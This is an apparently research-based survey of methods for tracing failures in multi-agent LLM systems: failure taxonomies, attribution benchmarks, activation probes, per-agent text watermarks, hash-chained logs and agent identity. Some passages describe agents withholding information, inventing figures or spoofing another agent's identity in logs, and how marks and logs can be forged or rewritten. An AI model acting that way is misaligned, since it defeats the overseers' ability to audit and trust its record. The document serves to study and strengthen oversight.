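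Each participant diagnosed one case with DiLLS and a different one with a chronological log, and had 20 minutes for each. Sheng and colleagues balanced the assignments so that three people examined each case with each tool.

| Measure | Chronological log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per participant | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures that all three participants reported | 20% | 58% |
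| Share of failures that only one participant reported | 50% | 17% |

The differences in failures and confidence were statistically significant, and participants also rated the work as less demanding with DiLLS. The advantage was clearest for impractical plans and for actions the team had skipped. A reader looking for a skipped action in a chronological log has to scroll back and forth between the plan and the work, and one participant called the results "often inaccurate".

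These results do not show that DiLLS made the diagnoses more accurate. Sheng and colleagues had no list of correct answers, so some of the additional failures may have been false alarms. They asked participants for evidence of each failure, which probably removed the weakest claims, but nobody tested the proposed fixes. The higher agreement is encouraging, but DiLLS marks the same actions as failed for every reader. If a mark is misleading, three people who follow it will still agree, and their higher confidence would make matters worse.

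A follow-up could use runs with planted faults, as Wang did, and count both the faults readers find and the ones they report by mistake. All four cases in the study came from one team of agents, so it is also unclear whether a summary would help readers as much with a single agent's log.

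## Naming the agent and the step that caused a failure

Sheng and colleagues had no correct diagnoses to check their participants' answers against. Other researchers have asked experts to read hundreds of runs and label what went wrong. In one project, the experts labelled the kinds of failure. In two others, they labelled the agent and the step at fault, so that the researchers could score a program on how often it finds them.

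### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures into 14 modes, which they called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The shares below come from more than 200 runs of seven systems.

| Category | Share of failures | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the assigned role; repeating finished steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
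| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly |

The annotators started without a preset list of failure types. They read more than 150 runs from five of the systems, labeled whatever went wrong, and compared each new label with the existing ones, stopping when they learned nothing new from further runs. Each annotator spent over 20 hours on this.

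Three annotators then independently applied the draft list to the same five runs. Their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They split, merged and redefined modes, tried again on other runs, and reached 0.88. This high score comes from 15 runs, and the annotators had spent hours settling the definitions together, so someone who only read the definitions would probably agree with them less often. OpenAI's o1 model, which the researchers used to label runs automatically, agreed with the experts with a kappa of 0.77.

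Only two of the 14 modes, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, require a second agent by definition, and together they make up about 2% of the failures. A single agent can also misread a task, repeat itself or stop too early. But a team's structure may have contributed to many of the other failures. For example, an agent may drift off a task because another agent described it badly. Cemri and colleagues labelled no single-agent runs, so we can't tell from their percentages which failures a simpler design would avoid.

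They do argue that better models alone won't solve the problem, because even an organization of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. The systems they studied ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3 and failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks, so the shares of each failure type may be quite different today. The shares also vary with the runs included, and an illustration of the method in the same paper puts verification failures at 31% instead of 21%.

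At least one MAST failure mode, incorrect verification, is still common with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs with three of these models and found it far more often in failed runs than in successful ones. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Since half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained incorrect verification, finding it in a failed run doesn't prove that it caused the failure.

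*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's categories come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps a private context, some of MAST's failure modes don't arise, but new ones appear, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a needed ability.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

A label such as "incorrect verification" describes an error but doesn't identify which agent made it or at which step. To study how to locate errors, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the benchmark Who&When from 184 failed runs. The benchmark has 126 short runs by teams that the program CaptainAgent assembled for each task, and 58 mostly longer runs by Magentic-One.

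Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, let τ be the actual run, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The decisive step is then

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

A newer benchmark, TraceElephant, uses a different definition. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

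t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

The agent at fault can differ between the two definitions. Suppose the asset manager adds a fourth agent, D, to check every figure in the report against the source data. Agent C invents an earnings figure at step 4. At step 6, D approves the report, and the client receives it.

Under Who&When's definition, the decisive step is 4 and the agent at fault is C. Correcting step 6 would also have saved the report, but step 4 comes first. Under TraceElephant's definition, the run can still recover after step 4, because D's job is to catch such errors. Failure becomes inevitable when D misses the invented figure, so the decisive step is 6 and the agent at fault is D.

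Either answer could help a developer, who might change C's instructions to reduce invented figures or improve D's check to catch them. An auditor needs to name both agents, because C made up a number and D's check failed to catch it.

Both definitions also require judgement. If a run contains two independent errors, correcting one may not save it, unless "adjusting the later steps" includes correcting the other. And since language models choose their words partly at random, a lucky continuation might save almost any run. Chen and colleagues therefore judge each agent by the responsibilities of its role, but roles can be vague. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user wanted a place within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator noted the requirement at step 14, the web agent overlooked it at step 16, and the answer at step 19 violated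 it. It isn't clear whether the orchestrator should have passed the requirement on more explicitly or the web agent should have noticed it.

Zhang and colleagues' three annotators spent about 84 hours on the 184 runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain and settled those by discussion. They did not rerun the systems to test whether a correction would have worked, so the labels are expert opinions about what would have happened.

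Some benchmarks test for something other than the decisive step. According to *DCFA* (2026), TRAIL covers every error in a run, and AgentErrorBench covers mistakes that set off a chain of further ones. A score on one benchmark therefore can't replace a score on another.

### Three ways to ask a language model

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a language model find the decisive step:

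- **Whole trace.** The model reads the full log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one step at a time and decides whether it contains the mistake. The search ends at the first yes.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

A model given the whole trace may miss details in a long log. If it instead checks one step at a time, a single false alarm ends the search before it reaches the real mistake. Binary search takes seven decisions to find one step among 128, and any wrong decision rules out the correct step. A model that made each decision correctly 90% of the time would find the step in 48% of such runs (0.9⁷).

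In 2025, GPT-4o did poorly with all three methods. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole trace (53.5% on average) and the right step most often when it went step by step (14.2%). On the short runs, reading the whole trace identified the right step less often than random guessing would have (about 13%, against 19%). On the long runs, going step by step used about 88,000 tokens per run, five times as many as reading the whole trace.

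Even those results had some practical use. In the long runs, GPT-4o's whole-trace answer was within five steps of the right one 43% of the time, which could help a person decide where to start reading. When the researchers added up the answers for all the Magentic-One runs, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often at fault. A developer deciding which agent to improve could use that total even though many of the individual answers were wrong.

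Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published these scores in October:

| Model | Step right, short runs | Step right, long runs | Agent right, short runs | Agent right, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
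| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |

These models probably used the step-by-step method, since the scores of smaller models in the same list match that method's results. With it, GPT-4o had found 15% to 26% of the steps that caused failures in short runs and 7% to 9% in long ones.

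We can't tell from the table which of these models is best. The test sets appear to contain only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, because every short-run score is a multiple of 1/63 and every long-run score is a multiple of 1/28. If so, Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.6 Sol on the long runs by only four correct answers, 11 to seven. The labels have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

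Another reason for caution is that models often diagnose the same run differently. When Ma and colleagues gave three models identical final responses and correct answers, the models differed on the detailed causes of failure. A company might therefore get a noticeably different list of causes depending on which model it uses.

### What a fuller record adds

Who&When mostly stores what the agents wrote and leaves out what they received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer could not reliably find the decisive step from the outputs alone. For example, a log of outputs from the asset manager's agents would contain B's table and C's invented figure but would not show that C never received the table, so C would seem to have ignored it.

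Chen and colleagues released TraceElephant in April 2026. To build it, they ran three systems 380 times and kept the 220 runs that failed. They put a program between each system and its language model to save every request and response. Each record includes the agents' full inputs, instructions and tool results, along with a description of the system and the means to run it again.

Three people with at least a year's experience of building multi-agent systems labelled the runs. Their initial agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed. Chen and colleagues write that they divided the runs among the three annotators, but they don't say how many runs were initially labelled by more than one person, so we don't know how many runs the agreement figures cover. But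 if experts with complete records often start out disagreeing about the step, a program that picks a different step from the label isn't always clearly wrong.

The best method that only read the records was an agent with tools for looking up the inputs and outputs of individual steps. Running on GPT-4o and given the correct answer to the task, it identified the agent responsible for the failure in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. Without the correct answer, it identified the agent in 59.1% and the step in 26.1%. These lower figures are closer to what an auditor could expect when nobody has checked the answer.

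The researchers then hid parts of the record from the same method:

| What the method could read | Agent right | Step right |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that the full record improves accuracy by 76% for steps and 22% for agents, and conclude that finding the step depends more on complete information. These relative gains differ because step accuracy started much lower. In percentage points, the gains are almost equal, at 13 for steps and 12 for agents. Developers who keep the default settings in the tracing tools that leave out message text lose much of the information this method needed.

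### Rerunning with a correction

A complete, runnable system also lets researchers test a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues did this in four stages:

1. The diagnosing agent reads the record and proposes up to three candidate steps. For each, it describes the mistake and what the step should have produced.
2. The software replays the run up to the candidate step.
3. It changes the input to that step to steer the agent away from the mistake.
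4. It checks the next three steps to see whether the expected result appears and whether the old failure returns.

Reruns raised the share of steps identified from 30.3% to 33.3%, which is about six more of the 220 runs, and raised the share of agents identified by less than a percentage point. This is a small gain for a method that requires a working copy of the system, including usable tools and websites.

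The reruns were also limited to three steps. Chen and colleagues stopped there because they had found that many failures come from the design of the whole system, so one correction may not be enough for the run to succeed. Longer reruns also pick up more random variation. A good result therefore means that the correction helped with the next few steps, but both definitions of a decisive step depend on how the whole run would have ended. Testing whether the correction changes that ending would require comparing how often many complete reruns succeed with and without it.

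### Diagnosing one agent and diagnosing a team

One of TraceElephant's three systems, SWE-Agent, is a single agent that fixes software faults. The other two, Captain-Agent and Magentic-One, are teams of agents that answer questions by searching the web and using other tools. Comparing them gives a rough idea of how easy each design is to diagnose. The table shows the share of decisive steps that each method found when given the correct answer or, for SWE-Agent, the test results.

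| Method | SWE-Agent (one agent) | Captain-Agent (team) | Magentic-One (team) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 29.6% | 29.4% | 25.2% |
| Binary search | 11.4% | 14.1% | 13.2% |
| Step by step | 6.8% | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Agent with lookup tools | 29.6% | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| The same agent with reruns | 34.1% | 32.9% | 33.0% |

With the lookup agent, the three scores are almost the same. SWE-Agent has no clear lead, which suggests that a single agent's continuous record doesn't make mistakes much easier to find. When the search went step by step, the single agent's mistakes were much harder to find. This may be because a coding agent often writes code that doesn't work, runs the tests and tries again. A model that stops at the first apparent mistake would stop at one of these attempts.

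Still, the comparison is weak evidence about architecture, because the systems did different work. A failed software fix comes with test results that may point to the fault, which a wrong answer from a web search lacks, but coding runs can also be long, with many repeated actions. Either difference could hide an advantage or disadvantage of the single agent. SWE-Agent also contributed only 44 runs, so its 29.6% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 44%. Chen and colleagues could isolate the effect of the design by running one agent and one team on the same tasks, with the same model, and comparing failures of the same kind.

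The agent-level scores compare different things as well. SWE-Agent is a single agent, so the annotators named the part of the program at fault, such as planning or tool use. The lookup agent identified the right part 63.6% of the time, while for the teams it identified the right agent 67% of the time. Knowing that a single agent failed while editing code is useful, but it doesn't help an auditor assign responsibility among agents from several suppliers.

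When a mistake occurs may matter more for finding it than how many agents there are. In Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues' method found 8% of the decisive steps in the earliest third of failures, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the latest. An orchestrator's bad plan may look reasonable until other agents have followed it for many steps, whereas a late mistake occurs close to the wrong answer. SWE-Agent and Captain-Agent didn't show this pattern, so having several agents doesn't seem enough to produce it. A system like Magentic-One, which explores and replans at length, may need extra checks on its first plan.

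Run length is probably another factor. In Who&When, GPT-4o's accuracy fell towards zero as Magentic-One's runs approached 130 steps. This would favour single agents when they take far fewer turns than teams, as they did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but not when they need as many steps.

### Graphs and trained models

Several research groups have tried to improve on plain prompting by giving a model the connections between steps. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the information behind a wrong answer back through the run. A language model then marks where an error entered, which steps passed it on and whether any step corrected it. Their program also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. It picks up to four candidate steps, and a model judges which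 correction would have made the run succeed, without rerunning it.

With GPT-4o and no access to the tasks' correct answers, the program identified the step that caused the failure in 50.0% of Who&When's short runs and 32.8% of the long ones. The next-best method in Liao and colleagues' comparison, by Wang and colleagues, also uses a graph and scored 45.6% and 29.3%. The gap on the long runs is two steps, 19 against 17. Wang and colleagues report a higher score on the short runs, 52.0%, probably because they gave their method the tasks' correct answers.

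The graph and the search for loops helped GPT-4o a lot. When it chose the candidates without them, it found only 29.4% of the steps that caused failures in short runs and 19.0% in long ones. But with plain prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra scored about the same as the full method, on what appears to be half of the benchmark. The full method also did worse with three newer open-weight models than with GPT-4o, and those models found about 40% of the steps in short runs. A developer with access to a strong recent model may gain less from building the graph.

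Other researchers train a model specifically for diagnosis. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes one such model, AgenTracer, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 2,500 labelled failures. Liao and colleagues list scores of 37.3% and 20.7% for AgenTracer, and 44.4% and 28.0% for a related model, GraphTracer.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller network that converts each step into a list of numbers, compares it with the steps before and after, and gives it an error score, with a mild preference for early steps. It identified the correct step in 29.6% of short runs and 23.0% of long ones, and the correct step was among its top three in about 60% of short runs and 30% of long ones. These results are far below the 95% that AgentTrace reached on its own planted faults, but AgentTrace and its scenarios were not designed for this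 benchmark. StepFinder took 0.61 seconds per short run, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest method that used GPT-4o.

### Reading the diagnosing model's activations

When a model identifies the wrong step, it may have missed the mistake, or it may have detected signs of it that its answer didn't use. Zheng and colleagues tested this by examining the diagnosing model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They didn't examine the activations of the agents that had failed, so the study doesn't show what happened inside those agents.

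The researchers gave each transcript to one of seven small open-weight models, with up to 7 billion parameters, and recorded its activations at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives a step the score

s = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. During training, the weights adjust so that steps the experts had labelled as decisive score higher than other steps. For a new transcript, the probe selects the step with the highest score.

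| Model | Best prompt, short runs | Probe, short runs | Best prompt, long runs | Probe, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 10.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2% | 46.0% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.1% | 44.4% | 7.1% | 21.4% |

For all seven models, the probe found the step more often than the best prompt did, on both short and long runs. On the short runs, the probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 answering in words.

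Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, meaning that the models have the information but don't express it. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted models were not. The probe may have learned what decisive steps tend to look like in this benchmark, including how early they come, without the model having recognized any mistake. Training the same kind of classifier on each step's position and a few simple features of its text could test this. If that classifier did nearly as well, the activations would add little.

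The probe's scores may also be too high. The researchers trained a separate probe at two places in every layer, or 56 probes for a 28-layer model, and don't explain how they chose the one they report. If they picked the probe that scored best on the test runs, luck would have raised its scores, especially with only 28 long runs.

They also tried to bring the information into the model's answer. Transformers contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier text the model draws on. Using labelled runs, the researchers found up to five heads that tended to focus on the decisive step, and up to five that strongly influenced which step number the model wrote. During a new diagnosis, they used the first group's attention to select a step and added a signal for that step to the second group. The model's written answer was then more accurate than with the best prompt in all 14 combinations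 of model and run length. It named the correct step in 22% to 38% of short runs and 11% to 29% of long ones. This is better evidence for a gap than the probes provide, because the selected step comes from where the model already focuses. But the choice of heads still depended on labelled failures from the same benchmark.

An outside auditor could use either technique without access to the failed agents' internal states, since each runs a small open-weight model on the transcript alone. A probe, however, scores each step without giving a reason. If it picked the step where D approved the asset manager's report, the auditor would still have to read what D received and compare the report with the source data to find out whether D had missed anything.

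## Checking a run from the outside

Most methods for tracing a failure rely on the investigator having a trustworthy record of the run. Outsiders often don't have one. They may see only the finished product and its builder's description of how the agents made it.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had taken 21 hours to find a new enzyme system in viral DNA. Its report, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), says the agents did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, doubted that people had played so small a part.

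### What records could settle the enzyme dispute

*AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a Chinese newspaper report (张, 2026), describes the steps in the search for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude received a single prompt to look for interesting new ones. The agents narrowed almost 200,000 of these enzymes to about 3,500 candidates, then to 20. While looking at the raw DNA beside one enzyme, an agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats. It compared the enzyme with known families, searched the literature and submitted the find for human review.

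Mestre's team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing, and had shared unpublished work with Claude. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

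Anthropic's documents differ on how much of the work people did. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), a blog post that compares them, quotes the announcement, which limits the scientists' involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work". The technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The two accounts are compatible if Claude found the repeats in the first phase. The report cites session transcripts as evidence that Claude recognized the repeats by examining the DNA directly.

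An outsider could check how much people steered Claude to the find by reading the original prompt and every later message from a person, all timestamped. A prompt that asked for unusual enzymes would leave most of the work to Claude, while one that mentioned repeats in the neighbouring DNA would reveal much of the answer. The code that narrowed the candidates also matters, because a person could have written a filter that favoured enzymes near repeats. The most useful document may be the agents' report from the end of the first phase. If it already described the repeats, and someone can verify its date, the scientists' later directions can't explain the find.

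These records would still miss some guidance if the scientists had run several searches with different prompts and published only the successful one. Their choice would have contributed to the result, but the transcript of that search wouldn't show it. An auditor would need a list of all the searches.

A transcript shows what an agent read during the run, but not what the model had learned in training. To find out whether Claude had learned anything from the Copenhagen team's conversations, someone would have to search the training data for the team's unpublished sequences or its nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons".

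Better records also wouldn't settle whether the find counts as a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes the objection that noticing a strange cluster of genes is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The function of this system is still unknown.

### A mark in each agent's words

Anthropic has the transcripts of its search, but in other cases the records are gone, or someone has copied the agents' text into an email or report without them. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to recover part of the history from the text itself. Its method, Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), gives each agent a key that slightly changes which words the agent chooses.

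A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. IET adds three steps before each pick:

1. The software shuffles the vocabulary into an order that depends on the agent's key and the previous token.
2. It lays a fixed wave pattern over the shuffled list, which slightly raises the scores at some positions and lowers them at others. A setting called κ (0.8 in the main tests) controls the size of the change.
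3. It returns the vocabulary to its normal order, and the model picks a token.

After the word "profits", for example, agent B's key might favour "rose" and agent C's key might favour "grew". Either agent could still write either word, so a single choice is very weak evidence of which agent wrote the text. Over dozens of tokens, though, B's choices will match B's pattern more often than chance. The favoured words change with the previous token, so B doesn't keep overusing the same few.

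The auditor has a registry of the agents' keys. For each token in the text and each agent a, the auditor repeats the shuffle and looks up the pattern's value at that token, xⱼ(a). The score for a passage is the average over a window of w tokens, starting at token t:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)]

The author's key gives a positive average, and any other key gives an average near zero. Suppose the author's key averages 0.3 per token, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 64 tokens, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√64, or 0.125, so an average of 0.3 is fairly easy to tell from zero. Over 16 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.25, and random variation could easily hide the mark. Very long windows are also a problem because they often include text by several agents. Nian and colleagues got the best results with 64 tokens. With 256 tokens, accuracy was 77% in one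 run and 64% in another.

To find where one agent's text ends, the detector calculates the margin between the two highest agent scores. It then keeps a running total of how much this margin differs from its average. If the total moves far enough from zero, the detector places a boundary where the total is farthest from zero. It assigns each segment to the agent with the strongest mark, which gives the order in which the agents appear.

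### How much the mark recovers

Nian and colleagues tested IET on teams of four, five and six agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The agents communicated in a chain, a tree or a star (where all messages go through one central agent), and each combination of team size and layout had 484 conversations. The table shows how many tokens each method assigned to the right agent, from its worst combination to its best.

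| Method | Tokens assigned correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini reading the text | 19–32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 reading the text | 20–30% |
| Comparing passages with a profile of each agent | 73–77% |
| Two earlier watermarks, with a key for each agent | 74–84% |
| IET | 82–87% |

The two language models did little better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four agents and 17% with six. IET beat the better of the two earlier watermarks by only 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points, so most of the benefit comes from giving each agent its own mark. IET was much better at recovering the order of the agents. It scored 0.91 to 0.95 on a measure of how closely the recovered handovers match the real ones, where 1 is perfect, while the other watermarks scored at most 0.62.

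Even so, IET assigned 13% to 18% of the tokens to the wrong agent. A 64-token window also covers several sentences, so an auditor couldn't rely on it to identify which agent wrote a single invented figure.

The texts in these tests were the agents' outputs joined together, which made them easier to divide than many finished reports would be. In the asset manager's system, agent C writes the whole client report. C's mark would appear throughout, even in sentences that restate B's analysis, though a paragraph copied word for word from B would probably keep B's mark because the token choices would be the same. The text would contain no trace of the software that cut the table. The mark identifies the agent that chose the words, which may not be the one that supplied the facts or decided to include them, so it would reveal little about the team behind a report with a single writer.

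The order of the text can also differ from the order in which the agents worked. If two subagents search at the same time and the software prints their findings one after the other, IET would recover the printed order. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the printed order may not match how the agents communicated.

They also tested whether the recovered names help diagnose failures. They replaced every agent's name with "Agent" in transcripts from Who&When, the benchmark of failed runs, then used Llama 3.1 8B to look for the agent and step at fault.

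| Transcript and method of search | Agent right, no mark | Agent right, with IET | Step right, no mark | Step right, with IET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, whole trace | 54.3% | 54.2% | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Names removed, whole trace | 4.2% | 24.5% | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| Names removed, step by step | 0.0% | 21.5% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| Boundaries scrambled, whole trace | 24.5% | 36.7% | 9.2% | 9.5% |

The scores near zero aren't surprising, since a model can hardly name the right agent when all the agents have the same name. A fairer comparison is with IET's accuracy on the intact transcript, 45% to 65% of which it kept without the names, depending on the search method. Finding the step remained harder, and without the names every method scored below the roughly 19% that random guessing achieves on the benchmark's short runs. A stronger diagnosing model might make better use of the recovered names.

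Marking the text did not noticeably reduce the agents' accuracy on arithmetic or school mathematics. But each test had only 100 problems, so a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed. A larger κ makes the mark easier to detect but changes the model's choices more, so the researchers chose a moderate value.

### Editing, paraphrase and uncooperative builders

The mark consists of particular tokens in a particular order, so any rewriting weakens it. Nian and colleagues altered texts written by teams of four agents in several ways and measured how much accuracy fell.

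| Change to the text | Fall in tokens assigned correctly |
|---|---|
| Keeping only 75% of the text | 0.6% |
| Translating into French and back | 2.4% |
| Translating into Chinese and back | 5.3% |
| Replacing 10% of the segments with unmarked text | 5.6% |

These losses are small, but the researchers gave the detector the true boundaries between agents, which an outsider wouldn't have. Some of the mark survives translation, and a detector that knows the boundaries can combine all the evidence in a segment. Finding the boundaries in a rewritten text would probably be harder. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders did little damage even when the detector wasn't given the boundaries.

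The researchers expect heavier rewriting to weaken the mark further. An editor who rewrites a report from scratch, or has an unmarked model do it, would leave little to detect. The result could also mislead, because the detector always picks the registered agent with the highest score, even for paragraphs the editor wrote. A practical version would need to include a "none of these" result.

Extra keys in the registry barely reduce accuracy. When the auditor checked 12 keys for a team of four agents, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 86.0%.

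However, IET needs the builder's cooperation. Whoever runs the model can leave the mark out or give one agent another agent's key. Many businesses use a model through its provider's servers and can't adjust the scores of its whole vocabulary, so the provider would have to add the mark for them. Nian and colleagues assume honest agents and a trusted auditor, and don't address deliberate removal or forgery of the mark. In their experiments, they numbered the agents consecutively from 42. An attacker could easily guess these identifiers, so a real system would need secret ones.

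Keeping the keys secret creates another problem, because the key that detects a mark can also produce it. An auditor who can check for C's mark could therefore write a text that appears to come from C. Digital signatures avoid this by using a private key to sign and a public key to check.

### Three entries in a hash chain

A sealed log protects the record of the run instead of marking the text. It can include what each agent received, each agent's tool calls and the actions of ordinary software, none of which IET can recover. But unlike IET's mark, the log is not part of the text, so someone who has only the text must get the log from whoever keeps it.

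The fingerprints that link the entries of a hash-chained log come from a hash function, H, whose result changes if its input changes even slightly. Three entries from the asset manager's log might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent B sends 14,000 tokens | F₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | The software passes 8,000 tokens to agent C | F₂ = H(entry 2, F₁) |
| 3 | Agent C finishes the client report | F₃ = H(entry 3, F₂) |

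Suppose an employee later changes 8,000 to 14,000 in entry 2 to hide the loss. The edited entry no longer matches its fingerprint, F₂. The employee can recalculate F₂, but F₃ depends on the old F₂, so entry 3 no longer matches its own fingerprint. If the employee recalculates F₃ as well, the whole chain is consistent again.

The chain alone therefore doesn't stop someone who controls the entire log from rewriting it. An outsider also needs a copy of the original F₃, or a signature on it that the employee can't forge. The forged chain ends in a different fingerprint, so it won't match the original. Comparing them also shows whether someone has deleted the last entry, which can't be detected from the remaining chain alone.

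These checks can't detect that entry 2 was false from the start. If the software had recorded 14,000 tokens when it passed on 8,000, the chain would preserve the false number. The checks also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a research assistant with a hash-chained lab notebook, similarly notes that a mismatch proves something has changed, but a match proves only that nothing has changed since the assistant made the record.

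That assistant reduces the risk of false entries by having separate software, rather than the agent itself, record what the agent does. The software also labels the evidence that a step used or produced a file. The link is "observed" if a tool names the file it works on, and only "inferred" if a neighbouring step might have made the change. An auditor can then see which parts of the record to check first. The recording software can still have faults, and its operator can alter it before a run.

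In the enzyme dispute, a hash chain would have been most useful if Anthropic had given an outsider the last fingerprint on the day the search ended. The fingerprint would have revealed nothing about the enzymes. An auditor could later have used it to check that the transcripts were unchanged, including the record of when an agent first mentioned the repeats. But the chain couldn't have proved that no one had run an earlier search without recording it there.

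### Which agent an entry names

Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, found that a record in clinical research can look authoritative but name the wrong agent unless the system verifies each agent's identity. A hash chain would make later changes to such an entry detectable, but it would not show that the original name was wrong.

A log can record the wrong sender if it takes the agent's name from the message itself. Agent B can write "from agent C", and the log will list C as the sender. To prevent this, the system can give each agent a private key, have it sign its messages, and check each signature before recording the sender. A valid signature proves only that someone used C's key, so the system must also keep B from obtaining that key.

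When agents come from several organizations, a key needs further information attached to it. The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026), a proposal for networks of this kind, calls for a signed and versioned identity with details of what the agent can do and how to verify it. It argues that a display name or web address isn't enough, because other participants couldn't tell an approved agent from an imitation or an outdated copy.

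An auditor may also need to know which person is behind an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese scheme that splits this information between two bodies. The Ministry of Public Security's identity service verifies a person once and records which reference code belongs to them. A second body records which agents belong to that code, and each agent has its own key. Services that deal with an agent learn that it belongs to a verified person, but not who that person is. Identifying the person requires the records of both bodies. Those records could show whose agent made a call, but not whether the person asked for it or the agent misunderstood its instructions.

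### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include enzyme searches or market reports for investors.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The level of traceability must suit the system's purpose. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

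Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep its logs for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organizations that use it. Both duties cover only logs that the organization itself controls. Under Article 21, authorities can ask a provider for access to those logs.

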